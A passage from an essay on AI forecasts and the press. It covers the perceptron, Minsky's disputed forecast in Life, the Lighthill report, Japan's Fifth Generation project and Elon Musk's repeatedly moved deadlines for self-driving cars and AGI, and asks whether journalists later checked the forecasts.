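Other papers went further than the Times. *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book that turns the press coverage into poems, includes the exclamation "Shades of Frankenstein!" and an interview in which Rosenblatt, asked what the perceptron couldn't do, named love, hope and despair. In his 1962 textbook, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt complained that the popular press had behaved with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The complaint was fair about the first sentence of UPI's dispatch, but he himself had given reporters the ideas of a thinking machine, a space explorer and a conscious brain. He also had an interest in the outcome, since the Navy was paying for his research.

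### What became of the perceptron

The prediction of a conscious machine had no deadline, but UPI reported in 1958 that the Navy expected the first perceptron, able to read and write, in about a year at a cost of $100,000. SNAC's archive listing *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960* shows that the laboratory presented its machine, the Mark I, to the press on 23 June 1960, about a year late. The Mark I had 400 light sensors and could learn to sort images, but it could not write.

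In practice, the perceptron also needed human training. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches the machine to tell men from women using two switches, one for the sex of the person in each slide and one for "wrong" or "right". The machine misidentified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. Even so, O'Connor (2022) found declassified documents showing that the Central Intelligence Agency included the perceptron in its early research on recognising features in photographs.

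No known news story from 1960 compared the Mark I with the machine that was supposed to walk and talk. The best-known examination of the perceptron came from a rival. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out mathematically what such machines could not do. In a simple example, two lamps are connected directly to a unit that should output 1 when exactly one of them is lit. The unit gives each lamp a weight, *w*₁ or *w*₂, and outputs 1 if the total for the lit lamps exceeds a threshold *t*.

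- With both lamps off, the total is 0 and the answer should be 0, so *t* must be at least 0.
- With one lamp on, the answer should be 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*.
- With both on, the total is *w*₁ + *w*₂, which exceeds 2*t* and therefore also exceeds *t*. The unit answers 1 when it should answer 0.

No choice of weights avoids this. An association unit connected to both lamps would solve the problem, but the problem gets worse as the retina grows. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. The Mark I would have needed a unit with 400 connections, which would have defeated the purpose of combining many small observations.

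Networks with several layers of adjustable units do not have these limits, but in 1969 researchers had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the perceptron in this way would be fruitless. Many people came to believe that the book had proved neural networks a dead end. In the journal *Social Studies of Science*, Mikel Olazaran argues that this "official" reading owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming explicit rules, whose supporters by then had funding and institutional backing. He found that researchers at the time could reasonably interpret the results in different ways.

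Writers have also credited the book with starting an AI winter. Triple Ampersand (2020) repeats the common view that it led to a decade and a half without AI research. This can't be true of AI as a whole, because symbolic AI was doing well in 1970, when Life devoted a long feature to it. Neural networks did fall out of favour, but they returned in the 1980s, when researchers popularised an effective way to train networks with several layers. By the end of that decade, a team at Bell Labs had built a network that read handwritten ZIP codes. Much larger successes followed once graphics processors could run the calculations quickly and the internet supplied the training examples.

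By then, neural networks could read handwriting and translate speech, two of the abilities forecast in 1958. Their success shows that Rosenblatt had picked a productive line of research, though not that the perceptron of 1958 was nearly ready, because the later networks had many layers, learned by a different rule and used computers that did not exist in 1958. A critic who concluded from the failures of the 1960s that neural networks would never work would also have been wrong. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, before any of these advances.

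### Shakey in Life magazine

Shakey was a wheeled robot, about as tall as a person, at the Stanford Research Institute in California. A computer in another room received signals from its cameras and sensors and used symbolic AI to plan its movements. The institute had proposed the project to the Air Force in 1965 as research towards reconnaissance machines, a goal it set for sometime between 1970 and 1980.

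Life brought the robot Shakey to a general readership in its issue of 20 November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described watching the robot receive a typed order to push a block off a platform that its wheels couldn't climb. The robot found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and knocked the block down. Darrach wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realised the robot was "thinking the same thing I am thinking".

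Darrach didn't tell readers that the task was a regular demonstration. Cyberneticzoo's *1967*, a page of documents and photographs on the robot, has pictures of Shakey performing it in October 1969, a year before the article. Darrach also wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could roam the moon for months, gathering rocks and bridging crevices, without a signal from Earth.

Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start educating itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Unlike most forecasts of AGI, this one included some resolution criteria. Counting from publication, the predicted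 period ran from November 1973 to November 1978.

Darrach took the forecast to other researchers. Many thought the timetable wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which would have meant 1985. He wrote that all of them agreed the machine would come. A few pages later, however, he mentioned experts who seriously doubted that circuits would ever capture the finer processes of the mind, and others who regarded talk of independent computers as "cybernetic hoopla". He dismissed the second group as mostly engineers preoccupied with hardware.

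The article also contained good reasons to doubt the forecast that a machine would read Shakespeare, perhaps as soon as 1973, though Darrach did not make the connection. Shakey understood about 100 words of written English. No program could handle a large vocabulary, and computers could hardly tell speech from noise. Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, and Papert remarked that it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary hadn't had her little lamb for lunch.

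### Whether Minsky said it

Minsky maintained that Life had misquoted him. Two histories of the field, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), discuss the episode. Every later version of the quotation comes from Darrach's article, so whether to accept it depends on how far one trusts the article.

Some things count in Darrach's favour. He quoted the words directly and attributed them to a named person who could object. He also said he asked other researchers about the timetable, which makes sense only if he had one to show them, although he is the only witness to that as well. The forecast fits the other remarks he quoted from Minsky, including a warning that if computers took control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and might, with luck, become pets. Minsky also had reasons to talk up the field. According to the IEEE Computer Society's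 *Marvin Lee Minsky*, he directed MIT's main AI group from 1968 and its AI laboratory from 1970, and Darrach reported that the Pentagon paid for most AI research.

On the other hand, Darrach was careless with easily checked facts. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the robot's name throughout. He gave Minsky's age as 42, when Minsky had turned 43 that August, though the interview may have taken place earlier. The best evidence for Minsky is his own 1967 textbook, where he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". A generation is usually taken to be 25 to 30 years, several times longer than the three to eight years reported in Life. Minsky could have become more optimistic by 1970, or been less guarded in conversation than in print. Darrach could also have dropped a condition, for example that the three to eight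 years would start once researchers had solved some particular problem.

The two men probably did discuss a timetable, but nobody can now establish what Minsky said about it. It is fair to say only that Life attributed the forecast to Minsky and that he disowned it. Many retellings leave out his denial. *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on the site AIWS.net, renames the robot "Shakey the Dog", calls the forecast a "bold claim" of Minsky's, and does not mention that he denied it.

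Life also published forecasts that don't depend on the disputed Minsky quotations. Unnamed researchers gave the 15-year estimate, and Darrach himself wrote that Mac Hack, an MIT chess program, would "probably master the masters" in four or five years, or by 1975. A different machine became the first computer to earn the title of chess master in the United States, in 1983.

### Nobody came back in 1973 or 1978

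Shakey's designers had replaced nearly all of its software by the end of 1971, but funding for laboratory robots was shrinking. The robot was last demonstrated publicly in the summer of 1973 and then permanently retired, a few months before the earliest date Minsky had predicted for his machine. In November 1978, no computer came near the general intelligence of an average person. Some of the individual skills came much later. Language models can now discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but greasing a car and having a fight also require a body.

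No known news report from 1973 to 1978 checked the forecast, which counts as silence on the four-step scale. Life couldn't easily have done so for most of that time, because it stopped weekly publication at the end of December 1972 and appeared only in occasional special issues until it returned as a monthly in October 1978, just weeks before the later deadline. This is an innocent explanation, and a common one for long-range forecasts, since a publication can easily close before the deadline. But it doesn't explain why other newspapers and magazines left the subject alone. McCorduck's history, published the year after the later deadline, was an early return to the episode, and it reached far fewer people than Life had.

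### The Lighthill report

The closest thing to a public reckoning in those years took place in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view of AI. He finished his report in 1972, and the council published it with replies from researchers in 1973.

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, which he called the bridge between them, was the building of robots and general problem-solving programs. He thought A and C were worthwhile, although progress in both had disappointed him, and that B had largely failed. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities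 as a problem gets larger. A program that has ten options at each of three steps must consider 1,000 sequences, but with twenty steps there are 100 billion billion. He argued that programs coped with a table of toy blocks because their designers had supplied knowledge of that small world, and that they would not cope with the real one.

A televised debate followed in May 1973 at the Royal Institution in London, for the BBC series *Controversy*. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Three researchers opposed him: Donald Michie of Edinburgh, Richard Gregory of Bristol, and John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy rejected Lighthill's three categories. He considered AI a science in its own right, the study of how any system can solve problems and reach goals, rather than a bridge between two other fields. He also pointed out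 that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was finding ways around it.

Lighthill compared researchers' earlier hopes with their results, which no newspaper is known to have done at the time. He wrote that people who entered the field around 1950 and 1960 had expected far more than they had achieved by 1972, and he called machine translation the most notorious disappointment. He also reported that respected scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000, neither of which arrived by its date. He advised readers to consider how earlier predictions had turned out before they believed these. Neither the report nor the debate assessed the forecast in Life. Minsky did not take part, and even the earliest deadline was still six months away.

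The report led the council to cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities. Historians usually count this, along with cuts in American military funding, as part of the first AI winter.

Lighthill predicted that the field would break apart over the next 25 years, with automation and brain research joining neighbouring sciences and the attempt to unite them fading. He was roughly right. By around 1997, when that period ended, most AI researchers worked on narrow problems such as speech or vision. His stronger claim, that a general-purpose machine was a mirage, had no date and has held up less well, because a single language model, built from descendants of Rosenblatt's perceptron, can now translate, write programs and answer questions about law or chemistry.

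## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981 to 1992

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference in Tokyo to announce a ten-year programme to develop a new kind of computer. Engineers had counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, and MITI called this one the fifth. American and British readers soon read that Japan was building computers that could think. When the programme closed in June 1992, The New York Times reported that it had missed many of its goals. No newspaper is known to have followed up the forecasts of 1954 or 1970 in the same way.

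### Machines for logical inference

The project's official subject was "knowledge information processing", which meant computing with facts and rules as well as with numbers and records. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down statements and the computer deduces answers from them. Suppose a program contains the facts that Hana is Ken's parent and Ken is Yuki's parent, and the rule that a parent of someone's parent is that person's grandparent. To find Yuki's grandparents, the computer looks for a parent of Yuki and finds Ken, then looks for a parent of Ken and finds Hana. Each such deduction is called a logical inference.

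A program with thousands of facts and rules has many paths of reasoning to try, and an ordinary computer follows them one at a time. The Japanese planned parallel machines, whose many processors would follow different paths at once. They planned to write all the software, from the operating system to the applications, in one family of logic programming languages. But parallel hardware could not remove the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. If each step of reasoning offers ten options, a thousand processors can search at most three steps further than one processor in the same time.

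KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned chapter of an online course, describes a preliminary study from 1979 to 1981 and three planned stages of work. Engineers would develop basic techniques on existing computers until 1984, build workstations and small subsystems until 1988, and then build the final prototypes. The last stage ran a year longer than planned. A new institute, ICOT, opened in 1982 with about 40 researchers, most of them on loan from computer companies. Ten years later it had about 200, according to Michard (1992).

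The historian Colin Garvey's essay *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), which covers the American reaction, gives the planned budget as $500 million. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the final cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

According to KubeDojo, the planners dropped machine translation and most pattern recognition from the practical goals before work began. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, said the project was closely related to AI but was not an AI project. In 1992 he complained that the world had formed an exaggerated picture of the project, which he traced partly to MITI's own 1981 conference.

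### Computers that "see, listen, talk and think"

In April 1983 the New York Daily News ran a story by its science editor, Edward Edelson, about a Japanese effort to make supercomputers that could "see, listen, talk and think" (transcribed by the blogger rbielak in *Blast from the past*). Edelson wrote that if the effort succeeded, computers of the 1990s would translate between languages, obey spoken commands and pick out one speaker among several. The planners had already dropped most of these applications.

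Edelson's story included a skeptic, Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, who thought the Japanese goals unrealistic and expected machines that dwarfed human intelligence to take "the next couple of centuries". But Schwartz agreed with the project's admirers that the dominant supercomputers of the future would probably be Japanese unless American researchers got organised, and Edelson ended the story on that point.

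The Fifth Generation machines were often mistakenly called supercomputers. *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in a computing journal, lists supercomputing and robotics as separate national projects. Treating these projects as one made a programme that began with 40 researchers look like Japan's whole effort in advanced computing.

Some coverage treated the project as a contest. In June 1983, Science News ran the headline *U.S. Challenges Japan in Planned ‘New-Generation’ Computers* (1983). Home-computing magazines also covered the project. In July, Thornburg (1983) opened *The Fifth Generation*, a column for Compute!, by remarking that George Orwell had seriously underestimated how much technological innovation there would be by 1984. *Generation Gap*, apparently from a British magazine, listed Japanese targets in hardware, software, interfaces, expert systems and AI, and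 explained that the Japanese were putting so much work into software because faster chips would not be enough.

Creative Computing (1984) printed two very different accounts of the project in its August issue. One, an extract from a book about the project, opened with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and its use by Japanese naval officers. The other, ten pages later, was an interview with Fuchi, who talked about the study of thought processes and the need for better personal computers.

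### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's race

The extract came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and Pamela McCorduck, the historian who had written about Minsky's disputed forecast. Feigenbaum was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One of them, PUFF, diagnosed lung disease at a California hospital using one doctor's methods. Such systems were slow to build. Edelson reported that an interviewer needed about an hour to get one usable rule from an expert, and a system might need thousands.

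As Garvey summarises it, the book argued that knowledge would become more important to national wealth than raw materials, so Japan, which had few raw materials, had to dominate computing and build a knowledge industry. It concluded that Japan's national AI project must be an attempt to do this, and predicted that success would make Japan the world's dominant industrial power. It warned that the United States would be left as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" unless it started a large project of its own.

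The third step was the weakest, because the Japanese plan included no commercial products. Feigenbaum also had a stake in the conclusion. He had praised the project in an invited speech at the 1981 conference and called for more international collaboration, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Garvey argues that when researchers' promises no longer impressed funders, they found they could win support just as well by pointing to a threat.

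Reviewers recognised the book as advocacy but were not necessarily sceptical. In *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a 1984 review for The Press in New Zealand, Birss called it a polemic that achieved its aim. Birss also quoted the British electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair's endorsement of the book: "If we lose, we are out of the game."

Japan's project cost $417 million and helped prompt other governments to fund rival programmes with much larger combined budgets. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion. Britain's Alvey programme had $500 million, and a European programme, ESPRIT, had $1.5 billion over five years. Feigenbaum later said the book had "a huge influence" on the American programme by winning over congressional staff. He was again speaking about his own success, and military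 needs and existing worries about the computer industry also played a part.

### What AI researchers warned

John McCarthy, who had defended AI against Lighthill in 1973, reviewed the book for the magazine *Reason* in April 1984. Haddad (1984) copied the review to an online discussion group under the title *fifth generation*. Eight years before the project's deadline, McCarthy described its result quite accurately. He thought building parallel machines for logic programming was a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed, but that common sense needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one".

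Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, pointed out in the New York Review of Books in October 1983 that the new claims were nearly identical to ones Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had made in 1958. Simon and Newell had written that machines that think, learn and create already existed. General readers got this follow-up 25 years late, because somebody had revived the claims.

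The best-known warning came from a panel at the August 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), opens with Drew McDermott of Yale describing a worst case for five years later. In it, Strategic Computing collapses because its driverless vehicles don't work, the Fifth Generation makes no progress, and the Japanese government pulls out. Every AI start-up fails, large companies lose interest, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

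McDermott was offering a scenario, not a forecast. He immediately added that he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". The other speakers disagreed about the danger:

- Roger Schank of Yale, who had just started a software company, expected trouble from big business. Companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. When these groups disappointed them, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".
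- Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but government money to continue. A questioner recalled that the agency had cut its speech research in the 1970s. Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at nil.
- John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI. They would simply become better informed.
- B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State predicted an "AI dusk", a smaller and less fragile boom.

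Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, told the researchers that the main problem with AI coverage was that reporters and researchers had different ideas of which issues mattered. He considered press deadlines and headlines lesser problems. He suggested that researchers work out what a good story about AI would contain before complaining about the bad ones.

Later accounts have changed the details of this discussion. *AI winter* (2021), apparently a copy of an encyclopedia entry, says Schank and Minsky warned that disappointment would "certainly follow". Minsky was not on the panel, and Waldrop mentioned him only as a fellow guest at a different event that week. The same page says a winter spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, whereas Schank had argued that the press made no difference.

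### The winter of the late 1980s

The milder version did happen. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain and prone to errors in cases their rules didn't cover. That year Jacob Schwartz, the sceptic in the Daily News story, took charge of DARPA's computing office and made the cuts to AI spending that Ohlander had thought would not happen.

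Other parts of McDermott's scenario had not come true by 1989. Japan was still paying for the Fifth Generation, and money was moving into neural networks. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reprints a February 1989 article in which Naomi Freundlich reported that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks and that a DARPA study had recommended spending $400 million over eight years. The winter mainly hit expert systems and other programs built from hand-written rules, the approach Feigenbaum had presented as the future of computing. Neural network researchers, who worked in Rosenblatt's tradition, were doing better than they had for twenty years.

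### What Japan had by 1992

ICOT built five models of its parallel inference machine. The largest had 512 processors, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan's online Computer Museum. ICOT also produced a logic programming language, KL1, and a complete operating system written in it, and MITI gave the software away. How successful this was depends on whose goals it is judged against.

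| Aim | Who set it | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel inference machines and software to run them | The project | Achieved, though an early target of 1,000 processors became 512 in the largest model |
| Original research shared with other countries | The project | Achieved |
| Clear proof that logic programming was the better approach | Its supporters abroad | Not achieved |
| Computers that translate and obey speech | Press reports | Not achieved |
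| Japanese dominance of world industry | Feigenbaum and McCorduck's forecast, if the project succeeded | Did not happen |

The third row comes from the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, one of the foreign experts the organisers invited to evaluate the project. In his *Report* (Shapiro, 1992), he judged that it had reached its technological goals and raised Japan's standing, but that its applications showed only that the approach was practical. He blamed this partly on ICOT's decision to develop the applications itself instead of leaving them to people who needed them. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, another evaluator, Bibel (1992), praised the use of logic to design hardware and software together and the large gains from parallelism.

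These verdicts should be discounted somewhat, because most of the speakers at the evaluation workshop worked in the field the project had supported. Shapiro himself joked that the workshop resembled "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with a "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to urge them to keep ICOT open. The speakers still criticized ICOT, chiefly for spending too much on hardware and for producing software that ran only on its own machines. Hervé Gallaire, another evaluator, found that the results had seen little practical use and had little direct effect on manufacturers.

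A two-year follow-on project moved KL1 to ordinary computers, and ICOT closed in 1995. Computers that hold conversations and translate speech arrived decades later through neural networks. Those networks run on massively parallel hardware, so the planners were right about one of their two main technical choices.

### Why newspapers reported the outcome

American newspapers began comparing the project's results with its promises before it ended. In October 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* said Japan had promised a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands, then reported that this one "doesn't talk". Chris Mead, a trade newsletter editor, pointed out that the Japanese had originally promised 1,000 processors and now had 64. Fuchi replied that the main goal was now parallel processing, not language comprehension. The article also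 quoted American scientists who were impressed. Its description of the project as a "multibillion-dollar" effort overstated the cost several times over.

Andrew Pollack covered the closing conference in Tokyo for The New York Times in an article of 5 June 1992 headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". He recalled the fear the project had once caused in the United States and reported that it had failed to meet many of its goals or to produce technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. He also reported that experts found some of the work impressive, and that Fuchi blamed outsiders for exaggerating the project's aims.

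This is step 3 on the four-step scale of follow-up, a retrospective that names the forecast. It is unclear whether Pollack or the Times had covered the launch. If neither had, the Times was checking a forecast that other publications had spread. That helped the public just as much, but it is weaker evidence that newsrooms revisit their own stories.

The story was easy to write partly because the project had a fixed end date, so editors knew years ahead when to send a reporter. It also had a public budget, which showed readers how much was at stake, and a ministry that had to answer for the result. The closing conference brought the machines, the director and his critics to one city for a week. The forecast in Life had none of these advantages. The ALPAC report did examine public spending, but it had no connection to the date Dostert had given.

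National rivalry probably contributed too. Garvey observes that American computer experts declared the Japanese project a failure but did not hold Strategic Computing, Alvey or ESPRIT to the same standard, though they also had public budgets and responsible agencies. One participant at a Strategic Computing conference had already called that programme a success because "We've got the money." Alex Roland and Philip Shiman published a full history of Strategic Computing in 2002, nine years after it ended.

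## Elon Musk's moving deadlines for driverless cars and superhuman AI

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. He has been predicting dates for self-driving cars since 2013 and for human-level AI since at least 2022. Unlike Japan's Fifth Generation project, his forecasts rarely come to a scheduled end. By the time one date passes, he has usually announced another, and journalists report the new date rather than the missed one.

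In December 2015, Elon Musk told Fortune that Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) described the goal as a car that could operate "in any condition and on any road". *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 he told Tesla's shareholders he was 99% confident that its cars would drive unsupervised, with nobody watching the road, "everywhere on Earth next year". Over the eleven years between the two statements, his deadline moved from about 2017 to 2027.

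### Twelve forecasts and their outcomes

| Date | What Musk forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | A Tesla in which you could "go to sleep and wake up at your destination" | 2023 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York as a demonstration | End of 2017 | Missed |
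| Apr 2019 | "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025 |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Still open |
| Apr 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed on most readings, though Musk named no test |
| Jan 2025 | An unsupervised paid taxi service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Partly met. It opened on 22 June with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat |
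| Apr 2025 | "Millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Second half of 2026 | About 1,300 robotaxis in early December 2026 |
| Jul 2025 | Robotaxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Jan 2026 | Fully autonomous Teslas in "dozens of major cities" | End of 2026 | Eight cities in early December 2026 |
| 31 Aug 2026 | AI does "anything digital" at "a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | Still open |
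| 3 Dec 2026 | Unsupervised Teslas work everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | Still open |

Some of his smaller forecasts came true. In June 2025 he said a Tesla would soon drive itself from the factory to a customer's home, and one did. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began in April 2026 as he had said it would, though very slowly. These were predictions about what his own company would do within a few months. He has also missed predictions that short, as in February 2018, when he said the coast-to-coast drive would happen within "six months at the outside".

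Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, but if progress is happening at the expected rate, the remaining time should shrink. Musk said in December 2015 that full autonomy was about two years away, and in May 2017 that drivers could sleep at the wheel in about two years. In November 2018 he expected full self-driving the following year, and in each year from 2020 to 2023 he expected some version of it by the end of the year. The predicted wait got shorter over time, but each deadline passed without full self-driving. By 2023, anyone who had followed these forecasts had good reason to treat "this year" as an expression of confidence rather than an estimate.

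Musk admitted in July 2023 that he had been wrong in the past and might be wrong again, and in October 2024 that he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames". He also makes many of his forecasts conditional on regulatory approval, but that condition doesn't explain the missed deadlines very well. Texas had few restrictions on driverless vehicles when the Austin service opened with monitors in the cars, which suggests that Tesla itself was not yet ready to remove them.

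Musk's AI deadlines have moved both earlier and later. In 2022 and 2023 he said 2029, and in April 2024 he brought the date forward to the end of 2025. In 2025 he reportedly told xAI's staff that AGI might come by 2026. He then moved the date to the end of 2027, and by late September 2026 he was saying "2027 or 2028". If AGI arrives in 2029, his first forecast will have been more accurate than any of the later ones.

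Musk's claims changed as well as his dates. In 2024 he compared AI with any one person's overall intelligence. The 2026 version covers everything except physical work, so a system could be smarter than any single human and still fall short because it edits film worse than a good film editor. He didn't specify how to judge whether either forecast had come true. By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the April 2024 forecast failed, since GPT-5 scored only 57%. People who agree with Jensen Huang that AGI arrived in September 2026 could say that Musk was off by only about nine months, much less than in his forecasts for driverless cars.

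### What reporters added

Musk announced the million robotaxis at an event for investors on 22 April 2019, and some of the coverage gave readers grounds for doubt. The headline *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020* only attributed the forecast to Musk, but according to the summary beneath it, some experts thought Tesla was overselling its technology. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* placed the event in a timeline of Musk's earlier statements about autonomy.

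The forecast of April 2024 came from a live interview on X, Musk's social network, with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The fund was one of Tesla's largest shareholders, so Tangen was hardly a disinterested questioner. Reporters who wrote it up handled his record quite differently:

- In Fortune, Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, told readers that Musk had "accelerated his forecast".
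- The Irish Times (2024) was more specific, noting that a year earlier he had predicted "full" AGI by 2029.
- Cheddar called him "notoriously inaccurate" on timelines and pointed to his self-driving forecasts as proof.
- BusinessLive's *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (2024) had a firmer deadline in the headline than in the story, which said "probably by next year, or by 2026".

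A forecast for 2025 had failed by New Year's Day 2026, but one for "by 2026" could be read as allowing until the end of that year.

The 2026 forecast received less coverage. Musk made it on X in reply to Guillermo Rauch, who heads the software company Vercel. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal quoted the claim in its headline, *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*. The next day Musk told a G20 summit by video that, perhaps as early as 2027, AI would program so well that human developers could no longer compete. He also predicted more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each at least five times as productive as a person.

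凤凰网's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作* (2026) ("Musk: AI will take all digital work by the end of next year") shows how such a speech can spread between outlets without anyone examining it. The Chinese portal carried a story from a technology site, which credited unnamed "media reports". The story lists the predictions, calls the one about robots highly disruptive, and includes no earlier forecast by Musk and no comment from anyone else. On 23 September, Musk extended the claim to all fields and the date to 2028. Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* did include a doubt, though only from unnamed experts.

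Two reports on the shareholder meeting of December 2026 differed in whether they compared Musk's forecasts with his earlier ones. Ehsan was sceptical from an investor's point of view, explaining that the forecast was Musk's own and not company guidance, that each country has its own rules for driverless cars, and that courts and insurers have yet to settle who pays after a crash. He compared Musk's confidence with his more cautious answers a few minutes later, but not with the earlier deadlines. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* for China's National Business Daily, reported that Musk hoped China would approve Tesla's driver-assistance software that month, and noted in two sentences that at Davos in January he had expected approval in February. 刘 also asked Tesla's Chinese office for comment and got no reply.

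### Marcus's complaint

The best-known criticism of this coverage comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods will lead to AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, a newsletter of 2 September, opens with what seems to be Musk's latest prediction, then reveals that it dates from April 2024. Marcus compares it with the post of 31 August and concludes that Musk had "quietly" moved the date from 2025 to 2027. He writes that the media very rarely challenge Musk and usually just print what he says, which he calls "CEO said a thing" journalism, a phrase that the technology writer Karl Bode also uses. Pixel Envy's *‘CEO Said a Thing’ Journalism Props Up the Myth of Elon Musk* quotes Bode's view that such journalism involves "no actual journalism" and that nobody has gained more from it than Musk.

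Marcus's main example came from The Information, a technology news site. By his account, it relayed Musk's predictions about the economy and a billion humanoid robots without evaluating them. He credits the site with explaining why Musk wanted to build the robots, but thinks it should also have checked Musk's record on timelines and asked why his errors are so often in the direction that raises Tesla's share price. Marcus himself asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about the robot forecast. Brooks called it a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

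He makes the same charge against coverage of other executives, including an interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman that Alex Heath had just conducted for Time. He credits Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, with pressing Musk harder in an interview, and Ronan Farrow with pressing Altman harder in The New Yorker.

Musk has a clear financial interest in his predictions. According to Ehsan, Tesla's shares were trading at about 196 times the profits analysts expected for 2027, and investors had already priced in the driverless cars arriving on time. Gizmodo, which reported Musk's 2026 date for AGI alongside his failed 2025 one, argued that his treatment of AGI depends on what helps his companies at the time. It also noted that he had told xAI's staff to expect $20 billion to $30 billion a year in funding. But a desire to sell AI does not easily explain his 2014 warning that something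 dangerous might happen with it within five to ten years.

Marcus has a stake too, since he also makes forecasts and offers to bet on them. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, he recounts how he challenged Musk's April 2024 forecast and how an investor, Damion Hankejh, then offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk never replied. Marcus's stake doesn't make his observation about the press wrong, but "very rarely" is an estimate he made after becoming irritated, and he offers no count.

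### Follow-ups on Musk's forecasts

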